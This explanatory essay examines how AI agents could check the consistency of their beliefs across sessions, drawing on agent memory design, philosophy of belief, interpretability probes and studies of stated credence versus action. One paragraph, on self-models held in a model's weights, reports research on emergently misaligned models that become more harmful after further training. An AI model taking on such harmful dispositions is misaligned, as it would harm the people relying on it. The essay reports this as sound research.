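# Self-monitoring of belief consistency over time in AI systems

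## What would it mean for an AI system to check its own beliefs?

Self-monitoring of belief consistency is the ability of an AI system to detect when what it says or does conflicts with what it believed earlier. It would need some representation of its own beliefs, a way to compare its current output with that representation, and a way to respond when they conflict. This ability matters mostly for *agents*, which are programs built around a language model that work towards a goal over many steps, use tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and may keep notes from one session to the next. An agent that spends a week on one software project has far more opportunity to contradict itself than a program that answers a single question and stops.

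A belief here is a state of a system that represents something as being so and guides what the system says and does. The word has human connotations, but Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that engineers already use more neutral terms, such as models, goals and probabilities instead of beliefs, desires and degrees of belief. In his view, even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, whether or not we say it has a mind. Accounts of belief differ over how much more than this a language model would need to have beliefs.

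Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on Monday whether a software library is safe to call from several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time and share memory. If two threads use unsafe code at once, they can corrupt each other's data. The agent answers that the library is safe. On Thursday, in a different file, it wraps every call to the same library in a lock, which lets only one thread through at a time. Nobody asked for the lock, and the agent is now treating the library as unsafe. It may have learned something in between, or it may have drifted from one view to the other for no good reason. Or it may never have had a settled belief about the library, and would have given either answer on either day.

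### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts its *weights*, billions of numbers that then stay fixed while people use the model. Software splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes numbers called *activations*, layer by layer, and uses those from the last layer to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

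Besides its weights, a model can draw only on its *context window*, the text it receives as input. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write the model as a function f(p) → a, from a prompt to an answer, and stress that the function itself retains nothing between calls. A chatbot appears to remember previous remarks because the surrounding software resends the earlier conversation with every new message. The window has a size limit, which Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives as 1 million tokens for many of the company's current models.

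Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. These steps are ordinary tokens in the context window, so a conclusion the model reaches early in its written reasoning can influence what it writes later.

Engineers turn a model into an agent by adding what van Duijn and colleagues call a *harness*, ordinary code that assembles prompts, calls tools, stores information and keeps the loop going until the task is complete. Because the harness can write to a disk, an agent can have *memory* in a sense that the bare model cannot. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes an agent's memory from the stored state that any program has. He uses the term for state that counts as part of a continuing identity, including the agent's beliefs, experience, commitments and goals.

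This raises the question of what persists from one session to the next. A *model* is the trained network with its weights. An *instance* is a model together with the particular text in its context window, and one model can run as thousands of instances at the same time. Monday's session and Thursday's are two instances. Philosophers disagree about which of these things, if any, is the individual that a user talks to. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chalmers rejects the model partly because models, unlike instances, do not change during a conversation. Hardware is a poor candidate too, because no single machine maps neatly onto one conversation. A service may also switch models partway through a conversation, for instance from a standard model to a reasoning model. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favors virtual entities tied to memory threads that a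 conversation holds together. *Where is the Mind?* instead defends the single running instance, even if the model changes during the conversation.

The Monday and Thursday conversations are separate, so neither view clearly attributes them to the same thinker. For practical purposes, researchers can leave open who, if anyone, is thinking, but they must specify whose belief from Monday the code written on Thursday should agree with. The natural choice is the agent as its user encounters it, meaning the model, the harness and the notes together.

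### Where a belief can change

Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that are dormant. A person still believes that Paris is the capital of France while asleep, for example. On his account, a neural network would encode active attitudes in its activations and dormant ones in its weights. This division is harder to apply to agents because, as Foster observes, an agent's beliefs may be spread across explicit memory, retrieved context, accumulated summaries and the weights, and only some of these are explicit propositions. Changes can occur in at least three places, and what persists after a change depends on where it occurs.

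Any belief encoded in a model's weights may change when a developer retrains the model or replaces it with a newer one. If the new training data include a bug report about the library, the new version may treat the library as unsafe even though it never discovered the bug during its work. The agent's notes and project files survive the switch, but a different model now reads them. If the version stayed the same between Monday and Thursday, so did the weights, and whatever changed must lie elsewhere.

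During a session, each file the agent opens and each message it receives adds text to the context, which can change what the model later asserts even though its weights stay the same. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) examines this effect. The context can also lose text. When a Claude Code session nears the limit of the context window, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which could shorten "safe, provided that each thread opens its own connection" to "safe". The harness then reloads up to five files the agent has seen or edited, starting with the most recently modified, but for any file over 5,000 tokens it adds only a reference to the file's location. When the session ends, any context that nobody has saved is lost.

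**In stored memory, between sessions.** According to Anthropic, every Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window, and instructions from the user and notes the agent writes for itself carry information between sessions. The notes are plain text files, which the harness stamps with the time of writing, and they stay on the disk until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. At the start of a session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever comes first, and the agent opens the detailed files when it needs them.

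The agent also decides what to record in its notes. It skips whatever it could work out again from the code, including debugging fixes. Monday's answer about the library might well fall under that rule, in which case it would not be in the agent's memory. The session transcript would still contain the answer, but Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period. Thursday's instance may therefore have the same weights as Monday's instance but no access to what Monday's instance said.

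### The four steps of a self-check

In a *self-check*, an AI system compares an output, while running, with its *self-model*, which is whatever the system holds about its own beliefs and behaviour. The check has four steps, each harder than it sounds. The system obtains its present belief, obtains the earlier belief from the self-model, compares the two, and flags or repairs any mismatch.

*Obtaining the present belief.* On Thursday the agent has written a lock but said nothing about the library. One can infer its belief from the code, ask the agent directly, or look for an answer in its activations, and these methods may give different answers. Inferring a belief from code is especially unreliable here, because a lock is easy to add and corrupted data can do a lot of harm. An agent with a *credence* (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.9 that the library is safe might still add a lock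 to guard against the 0.1 chance that it isn't. In that case Monday's answer and Thursday's code reflect the same belief, so there is no inconsistency to report.

*Obtaining the earlier belief.* The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes three operations on an agent's memory M. Formation turns some of what happened, φ, into candidate memories (M′ = F(M, φ)). Evolution merges these with the old store, resolves conflicts and discards what seems useless, producing a new store E(M′). Retrieval then gives the model whatever is relevant to the current observation o and the task Q, written m = R(M, o, Q). Monday's belief can go missing at any of these steps. The agent may never write it down, a later clean-up may delete it, or retrieval may fail to fetch it. Some systems retrieve only when a task begins, and on Thursday the library may not come up until an hour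 into the task.

The stored version of a belief may be cruder than the original. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), most agent memories store each entry as one definite conclusion, so errors persist. A note that reads "library is thread-safe", for example, leaves out how sure the agent was. *Belief Memory* proposes keeping several candidate conclusions for each piece of knowledge, each with a probability that changes as evidence arrives.

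The system can compare the two beliefs by their wording alone if the note reads "safe" and the agent now answers "unsafe". *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *implicit conflict* for a harder case, in which a later observation invalidates an earlier memory without explicitly negating it, so the conflict can be found only through inference and common sense. The lock in Thursday's code conflicts with Monday's note in much the same way, and to see this the system has to work out why anyone would put a lock there. It also has to judge whether the change was a *revision*, which new evidence or better reasoning justifies, or *drift*, which nothing justifies, so that it doesn't treat learning as a fault.

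A system that finds a mismatch between its beliefs can flag it or repair it. Flagging means telling the user and changing nothing. Repairing means choosing what to change, and the right choice depends on how the mismatch arose. *PreCoMem* (2026), a memory design for dialogue agents, separates corrections, where the old memory was always wrong, from updates, where the old memory was true but the world has since changed. For a correction, the system lowers the weight of the old entry. For an update, it archives the old entry and creates a new one. In the library example, Monday's answer may have been a mistake, or the project may have switched on Wednesday to a release that is no longer safe.

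Without a rule of this kind, the results are poor. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) gives the example of a study advisor who learns in March that a student prefers German and in May that English is fine. A model that keeps its own notes either retains both values or overwrites one, and has no way to determine which is correct or why. *Hybrid AI Patterns* proposes storing each statement with the remark it came from and letting a newer statement supersede an older one without deleting it. Anthropic similarly warns Claude Code users that the agent may pick one arbitrarily when two written instructions contradict each other. Its audit command has the agent search the instruction files for contradictions and outdated content and propose edits, which take effect only if the user agrees. This is a working example of comparing and flagging, but it compares stored texts only with each other, not with what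 the agent would now assert or the current assumptions in its code.

A harness can call the same model twice, once to produce an answer and once to criticise it. The literature calls this self-reflection, but van Duijn and colleagues say it is debatable whether the model or the harness is reflecting. If "the system" means the whole agent, including the harness, the check counts as the system's own in either case. Whether the model has any view of itself from the inside is a separate question.

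### Three forms of self-model

Hu and colleagues classify agent memory by where it is stored: in explicit units such as text, in the network's weights, or in its internal states. A self-model can be stored in the same places.

The plainest kind of self-model is **stored text**, such as the notes a Claude Code agent writes for itself about what it concluded or how it works. People can read, date and edit this text, which also means it can be incomplete, out of date or altered by someone else. Chalmers has proposed a more thorough approach called *thought logging*, in which a separate system would read another system's beliefs, goals and credences from its computations and list them over time. An entry might record a judgement, at credence 0.8, that a certain chess move will win. He regards this as a long-term project, and no broad and reliable technique for it existed when he wrote.

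A self-model can also consist of **knowledge in the weights**. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) describes models that rate themselves as more harmful after further training makes them so, and as less harmful after another round of training reverses the change, with no examples of their behaviour in the prompt. This updating helps a model describe its present state but makes it harder to compare that state with the past, because the retraining that changes a belief may also change the model's account of that belief and leave no older version to consult.

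The remaining possibility is a **representation in current activity**, a pattern in the activations that stands for something about the system itself. This form has the least evidence. The closest example is models that can describe habits they learned in training, although nobody trained them to report on themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) traces the effect to a single *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations. But a vector that makes a model describe one of its habits is much less than a continuously updated representation of what the model believes. In an ordinary language model, such a representation would also disappear when the session ended, unless something saved it.

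On Thursday, then, stored text is the main way to find out what the developer's agent believed on Monday. The weights and activations are more useful for finding out what it believes now.

### Questions that the steps raise

- What in a language model could count as a belief about the library, as opposed to a tendency to produce one sentence or another?
- Which changes of belief are faults, and which are what a reasonable agent should do when it learns something?
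- How far do a model's answers agree with one another when someone asks the same thing twice, in other words or at another time?
- Do the activations give a better reading of the present belief than the answers do?
- Can a model observe its own beliefs, or does it work them out from its text as an outsider would?
- What does a self-check add to a log, which also preserves the past, and to training, which also compares outputs with a standard and corrects the system?
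- Once a system has found a contradiction, can it repair the right belief without damaging others?

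## What counts as a belief in a language model?

Depending on what a belief is, the coding agent's code, answers and activations either contain its belief about the library or are only signs of it. Philosophers had several accounts of belief long before language models existed, and under each one, a monitor (whatever part of the system carries out the self-check) would examine something different.

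### Three accounts of belief

According to *dispositional* accounts, to believe something is to tend to speak and act in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that someone who believes P tends to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. An agent that wants to finish quickly without corrupting any data, and believes that the library is safe, would tend to call it without a lock. A monitor built on this account would test the agent in many situations, checking whether it adds locks, whether it approves a colleague's code that has none, and whether it suspects the library when the program crashes. Since the belief is the whole pattern of tendencies, one stray answer wouldn't mean the agent had lost it.

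Eric Schwitzgebel holds a broader version, which also includes tendencies to think certain thoughts and have certain conscious experiences. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reading, he treats a being with only part of the usual pattern as a borderline believer. A language model without experiences could therefore be at most a borderline case, however closely its behavior matched a believer's. The idea of a partial pattern is useful for monitoring even apart from consciousness. An agent that calls the library safe but keeps locking it may have no settled belief about whether it is safe. An accurate report would then list what the agent says and does in which circumstances.

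*Interpretationism* ties belief to prediction. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a definition that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply to language models: a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Because the definition attributes beliefs and desires together, a monitor would find the combination that best predicts Monday's behaviour, do the same for Thursday's, and compare the two. If the same combination predicts the behaviour on both days, the agent's belief hasn't changed. Without some further limit, the definition would count even a thermometer as a believer, since one can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. Daniel Dennett therefore accepts such an attribution only where it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object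 or an artefact would.

*Representationalism* requires something inside the system that represents the belief's content and has the right effects. In Jerry Fodor's version, the inner state must be able to be true or false, have causal powers, and largely follow the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people act on their beliefs to get what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to the agents of Smallville, a simulated town whose residents run on GPT-3.5. Each resident has a file of English sentences recording its observations and goals, and the harness feeds the relevant sentences to the model when the resident plans its day. One resident's file contained the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and she invited the others and asked what activities they would like. Because the sentences can be true or false and affect behaviour, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude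 that the agents meet Fodor's conditions, with English as their language of thought.

If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, a note reading "library is thread-safe" can be one of the agent's beliefs, as well as a record of one. But the note has to affect what the agent does. If the harness never retrieves it, it has no effect on Thursday's code, and something else must explain the lock. A representationalist looking for the belief in the network without its files would have to find it in the weights or the activations. Psychofunctionalism, a stricter view, defines belief by its role in the best scientific theory of human thought. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that its supporters may deny that systems built so differently from people have beliefs.

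The accounts also differ on what evidence a monitor may use. Chalmers recalls two versions of a problem from the 1970s, in which an interpreter has to work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Donald Davidson's interpreter can use only the stranger's behaviour, while David Lewis's has every physical fact about the stranger. Nobody has had that much information about a human being. Developers come close with a language model, because they can read and change every number in the network, although they can't yet say what most of the numbers do.

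### Doubts about whether models have beliefs

Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that he infers how a system works from what it is for. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people keep track of what is true, at least some of the time, because it helps them reproduce. Training selects networks for good predictions, and keeping track of what is true may help with those too. This reply answers Shanahan's argument but doesn't show that language models have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that they may not have any. Shanahan's remark also concerns the bare network, so it doesn't settle whether an agent with tools and a memory has beliefs.

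*Going Whole Hog* (2025), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, defends the view that AI systems have cognition. *Where is the Mind?* places them among the philosophers who infer that language models really have mental states from how useful belief and desire are in explaining what the models do. Interpretationists can readily accept this inference, since they hold that a system has beliefs if and only if attributing them successfully predicts its behaviour. Representationalists will first want evidence of the inner state, and sceptics can accept every successful prediction and still call the beliefs a useful fiction.

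A monitor can track consistency without settling whether a language model has beliefs. It needs states that last long enough to measure and that affect what the system does. Chalmers proposes the term *generalized propositional attitudes* for such states, which represent the world as being a certain way whether or not they belong to a mind. He expects that researchers may have to replace "belief" and "desire" with more exact categories as they learn what AI systems contain.

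### Active and dormant beliefs

Chalmers distinguishes active attitudes, which are encoded in a model's activations, from dormant ones, which are encoded in its weights. This distinction affects what a monitor can observe. Philosophers call active attitudes *occurrent* and dormant ones *dispositional*. Chalmers suggests reserving the word "judgment" for an occurrent belief. For example, someone reading a table of results might judge that France has won more medals than Australia.

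Suppose the model learned in training that the library is thread-safe. While the agent works on the user interface, that belief is dormant, and a reading of the activations might not detect it. The simplest way to measure the belief is to ask about it. But a question adds text to the context window, and the agent may then consider thread safety in its next lines of code when it otherwise would not have. A monitor can avoid this by questioning a copy of the instance instead.

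Some beliefs don't fit neatly into either category because they are dormant but not stored in the weights. While a model processes text, it stores a key and a value, each a list of numbers, for each token at each layer. When it computes a later token, it compares the current activations with the stored keys and draws on the values whose keys match best. If the agent read an hour ago that the library is unsafe, that information may remain in the stored values, unused until the library comes up again. It disappears when the session ends.

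A monitor also has to distinguish a belief from other attitudes to the same proposition. Chalmers points out that a system may represent a proposition as a fact, a goal, or a supposition. A coding agent may well reason "suppose the library isn't thread-safe; what would go wrong?" A detector that only registered the concepts *library* and *unsafe* would wrongly report this as a change of belief.

### Four standards for an internal belief

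Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can establish what a language model believes. Economists measure people's credences by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive money and may not want it. They propose to look instead for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism by which the model marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and uses the mark to determine its output. Researchers usually look for one with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property such as truth from a network's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree, help to decide whether a probe has found a belief or something that merely resembles one.

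**Accuracy** requires the state to be mostly right about matters on which the model should be right. If true beliefs don't help explain why the model performs well, there is little reason to say it has beliefs. The test works only on settled questions, such as the capitals of countries, and not on contested ones, such as the merits of Keynesian economics. This restriction is a problem because, on settled questions, truth correlates with many other properties, such as being "true and easy to verify online".

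**Coherence** requires the state to respect logic and meaning. If the model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same mark as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The marks should also extend to combinations of sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model shouldn't mark both as likely.

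One of the best-known early probes met the first of these standards but failed the second. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained it on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. It was right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, depending on the layer and training method, even though they had trained the probe on other negated sentences. The probe therefore wasn't detecting what the model took to be true.

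A state can also be coherent but inaccurate. For example, a state that tracked what is true in some fictional world would obey logic but often be wrong about the real world. Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe for coherence instead of accuracy, and it was also unreliable on sentences with negations. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this happens because too many properties besides truth are coherent, including what most Westerners believe.

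**Uniformity** requires one method of reading a model's internal state to work across subjects. A probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about numbers or plants, because probes are meant to show what a model believes when nobody knows the answer in advance. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity. The direction in activation space that separated true from false differed between positive and negative statements about the same cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical standard, because a model with a different code for each subject might still track the truth, but nobody could read it systematically.

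**Use** requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. Researchers test this by altering the activations and observing how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards *false* makes the model recommend the newspaper, the model was using that state.

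Use matters most for self-monitoring. A state could be accurate, coherent and uniform but have no effect because no later computation uses it. A probe's reading of such a state on Thursday might be that the library is "safe", which matches Monday's note, even while the agent keeps adding locks as if the library were unsafe. Uniformity is the second most important, because a monitor would track beliefs about one particular project over a week. There is no set of settled facts about that project on which to test a probe, so a probe tested on other subjects has to work there too.

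### One number behind sixteen answers

Behaviour has turned out to be more informative than Herrmann and Levinstein expected, at least for simple choices. Smolin and Wilder tested interpretationism. If a model has a degree of belief about something, a single number should predict its answers to many different questions that depend on that belief.

They chose three domains. In the first, the model reads the profile of a patient from an American health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it sees the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which the players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges one of the players. In the third, it reads the description of a social science experiment and predicts which of two conditions gave the higher average result. Each domain has 500 cases, and for each case the model produces 16 outputs:

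- a probability between 0 and 1;
- a rating on a five-point scale of likelihood;
- a choice among five ranges of probability;
- one plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient;
- four decisions with a stated threshold, such as "screen if the probability is at least 20%";
- four bets with stated payoffs;
- four decisions with stated costs for the two kinds of error.

The last three groups pose equivalent decisions. If a bet wins r points when the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, someone with credence z in the disease expects to gain when z · r is greater than 1 − z, that is, when z is greater than 1/(r + 1). A bet that wins 4 points is therefore worth taking at credences above 20%. This is the same decision as one with a threshold of 20%, or one in which missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. The experiment used thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33.3%.

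Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that the following formula gives the probability of a "yes" to decision j:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

The function logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) maps probabilities onto the whole number line. The slope βⱼ determines how sharply the choice responds to the belief, and because it is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model's threshold for that decision is z = logit⁻¹(−αⱼ/βⱼ), where it is equally likely to say yes or no. With the invented values α = 2.2 and β = 2, the threshold is 0.25, and the model says yes about 10% of the time at z = 0.1 and about 90% at z = 0.5. Smolin and Wilder model the stated probability with a distribution whose average is z, which ties the hidden number to the ordinary probability scale.

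They fitted the constants for each of nine models on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred the hidden number z from the three reports of likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, or did the reverse. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The most capable models reached about 0.8 to 0.95 in all three domains, and the hidden number accounted for 60 to 90% of the variance in their answers. Weaker models did much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers or a more flexible curve made almost no difference.

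For the best models, the probability stated in answer to a single question gives over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers together. For example, if the other answers together had a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability alone would have a concordance of at least 0.86. The stated probability is much less predictive for weak models.

However, a model can have high concordance and still be seriously inconsistent. Each prompt has its own fitted threshold, so a model that was told to screen patients above 20% but screened them only above 60% could still score high if it ranked the patients correctly. Smolin and Wilder compared the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they plot, followed its instructions most closely. Weaker models often used different thresholds for equivalent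 decisions, and many accepted bets only at a higher credence. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used a single formula that included the instructed threshold to predict kinds of decisions and domains it had not been fitted on. For the most capable models, it still explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variance.

For an interpretationist, this is good evidence that capable models have degrees of belief, but it covers only isolated yes-or-no questions with all the evidence in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether the method would work as well for longer tasks, in which an agent's beliefs would have time to change.

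### When stated confidence and action come apart

Two other studies found gaps between models' statements and their actions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate context window, they asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The cases covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The researchers made no assumption about the models' preferences.

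The main test is whether the stated probability contains all the information the model used. If a model states a 30% probability of illness for many patients, and the ones it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions contain information that the stated number lacks. All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, though mostly by small margins. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A second test is whether a higher stated probability goes with decisions that make more sense if the patient is ill. In nine combinations it clearly did, in six the result was weaker or uncertain, and in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, it did not.

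Wilder co-wrote both papers, and the formula in the later one builds on the conditions in the earlier one. Yamin and colleagues test whether a model's stated probability could be its belief, whereas Smolin and Wilder treat it as one noisy measurement of a belief that they infer from many answers. Noise alone could make a model fail Yamin and colleagues' test. If its credence is 0.35 but it states 0.30, its decision will still reflect the 0.35. The two results are compatible because a strong model's stated probability is a good but imperfect measurement of its belief.

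*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports results that are harder to accommodate. Seven models estimated the probability of outcomes in open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then were shown the market's probability and placed bets. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives it 50% should bet that it will happen. Across all conditions, no model's bets matched its stated belief more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet the wrong way in a majority of cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they weren't simply unable to work out a good bet.

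Treating the market's probability as evidence doesn't explain the bets well, even if a sensible forecaster would do so. A forecaster who moved from 70% part of the way to 50% would still be above 50%, so the direction of the bet shouldn't change. One who moved nearly all the way would have little reason to bet on either side, and might then choose a side by chance. But each model mostly bet the same way under two different instructions about how to value its winnings, with correlations of about 85 to 90%, so something steady other than its stated belief guided the bets.

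This may not conflict with Smolin and Wilder's findings, since the two studies have no model in common. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini 2.5 and three small open models, all of them older than GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models also behaved inconsistently, and bets were among the prompts that affected them most. The tasks also differ. Pal and colleagues required the bet to match the stated number, while Smolin and Wilder offered bets without a market price, and most of their scores require only the right order. The most likely explanation is that the gap between what models say and what they do shrinks as they improve. To confirm this, someone would have to give the market test to the newest models, which may still fail it.

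### Whose belief is it?

Using any of these measurements means deciding what holds the belief, and there are several candidates. The previous section chose the agent as the user encounters it, for practical reasons. Evidence from inside the networks can help us judge whether that is also a natural choice.

Jonathan Birch has argued that the lasting partner in a conversation with a chatbot is an illusion, because only the transcript and the weights persist from one step to the next. *Where is the Mind?* answers that the stored keys and values carry much more than the transcript. When researchers asked Claude to continue a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for *rabbit* was already active at the line break and influenced the words that followed. If the service had switched to another model after "His hunger", the new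 model would have received those two words but not the plan to end on "rabbit", and might have chosen another rhyme. If the same model had moved to another server, it would have reprocessed the text and rebuilt nearly the same states.

The argument supports treating the instance as the holder of beliefs within a conversation. It doesn't apply across sessions, because Thursday's instance doesn't process Monday's transcript and so can't rebuild Monday's states.

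*Where is the Mind?* also regards personas as serious candidates. A *persona* is a stable profile that people can interpret as a character with its own beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train their models to be. Researchers have found directions in activation space that correspond to such traits, and adding or subtracting activity along them changes a model's behaviour on almost any subject. According to *Where is the Mind?*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that a direction encoding whether the model represents a claim as true or false varies with the persona, which suggests that the model does not keep a separate view of the facts behind whichever character it plays.

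Suppose that on Thursday the developer tells the agent to act as a hostile security reviewer. The agent calls the library unsafe, and a probe for truth gives the same result. If beliefs belong to the instance, its belief has changed without evidence. If they belong to an instance in a given persona, the reviewer and the assistant are two believers who disagree, and neither has changed its mind. *Where is the Mind?* also considers beliefs that belong to a persona of the model as a whole. On this view, Monday's assistant and Thursday's assistant could be one believer, provided that the model and the persona stayed the same. The paper doesn't choose among the three views.

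Smolin and Wilder tested whether beliefs belong to the model alone, in which case instances with the same weights and the same evidence should agree. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases from each domain, five times per case, without asking for a number. From each piece of reasoning, they then sampled five separate estimates of the outcome's probability. Estimates that shared the same reasoning were similar, and about half of the variance in the probabilities for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had produced.

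They also collected all 16 outputs after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. A model's answers after one piece of reasoning usually predicted, to some extent, its answers after different reasoning about the same case, so instances of one model do share beliefs. Answers that followed the same reasoning predicted each other better, sometimes much better. Part of the belief therefore comes from the model, and part forms while the instance reasons. They tested only two models this way, neither among the strongest, so the proportion may differ for others.

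### Reading the same belief on two days

The result about reasoning is compatible with the high concordance in Smolin and Wilder's main experiment because the two figures measure different kinds of variation. Concordance compares answers about different patients, and a model can easily rank a patient with several risk factors above a healthy one every time. The branching test compares repeated answers about one patient. A monitor that follows one belief through a week also compares repeated answers to one question, so the random part of a model's reasoning affects it much more than it affects concordance.

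Suppose an agent's stated credence that the library is safe varies between fresh sessions with a standard deviation of 0.10, although nothing has changed. The difference between one reading on Monday and one on Thursday then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a fall from 0.85 to 0.70 would be unremarkable. Averaging ten readings on each day would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.04, but only if the agent reasoned afresh for each reading. If half of the variance comes from the reasoning, as in the two models above, and each day's ten answers all follow one piece of reasoning, averaging would reduce it only to about 0.10.

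An agent could also save Monday's reasoning in its notes and reread it on Thursday. Its answers on the two days would probably agree more closely, because both would rest on the same reasoning. But this agreement would be weaker evidence of a stable belief, since the agent might be following its notes when fresh reasoning would have led to a different answer. The monitor would have to test the agent on the question both with and without the notes.

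The comparison should also keep the wording, persona and method of measurement the same. An agent's decision to add a lock on Thursday can seem inconsistent with the probability it stated on Monday because its threshold for adding locks is unusual, as with the weaker models that treated equivalent decisions differently. Comparing two stated probabilities, or two decisions about locks in similar code, removes that explanation.

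Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards do not include stability over time. They considered it but left it open, partly because philosophers agree less about how beliefs should hold together over time than at one moment, and partly because nobody had good methods for tracking a model's beliefs over time with probes. Leaving it out also helps self-monitoring, because if a state had to be stable to count as a belief, beliefs could not drift by definition and the monitor would have nothing to detect.

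## When is a change of belief an inconsistency?

If the coding agent calls the library safe on Monday and unsafe on Thursday, its answers contradict each other, but it may have done nothing wrong. Perhaps it ran a test on Wednesday that corrupted a file. Holding contradictory beliefs at the same time is a fault whatever the evidence, so that case is simpler, and the rules for changing one's mind build on it.

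### Beliefs at a single moment

Philosophers call the rules for how a believer's states should fit together *coherence norms*. The simplest forbids believing both a claim and its negation. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that such a norm may require a change without determining which belief to give up. A contradiction can also involve more than two beliefs. An agent might believe that every library in a project is thread-safe, that the parser is one of those libraries, and that the parser is not thread-safe. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three.

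For credences, the corresponding view is *probabilism*, which requires them to obey the laws of probability, so the credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 that the library is safe and 0.4 that it is not. The classic argument against this treats credences as prices. A contract that pays 1 if the library is safe is worth 0.7 to the agent, and a contract that pays 1 if it is unsafe is worth 0.4. A bettor can sell the agent both contracts for 1.1 and later pay out exactly 1, since only one of them can win, for a sure profit of 0.1. If the credences added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy both contracts instead. A set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss is called a *Dutch book*. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that no Dutch book can be made against an agent exactly when its credences fit some probability distribution.

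James Joyce's 1998 argument for coherence applies even to a system that never bets, because it assumes only that the believer aims at the truth. Hofweber and colleagues apply it to language models. Joyce's result covers the *Brier score*, a measure of inaccuracy that counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, then adds up the squared distances between the credences and those numbers. Credences of 0.7 that the library is safe and 0.4 that it is not score 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 if it is safe and 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85 if it is not. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35 score 0.245 and 0.845, so they are closer to the truth either way. For every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whichever claims turn out to be true.

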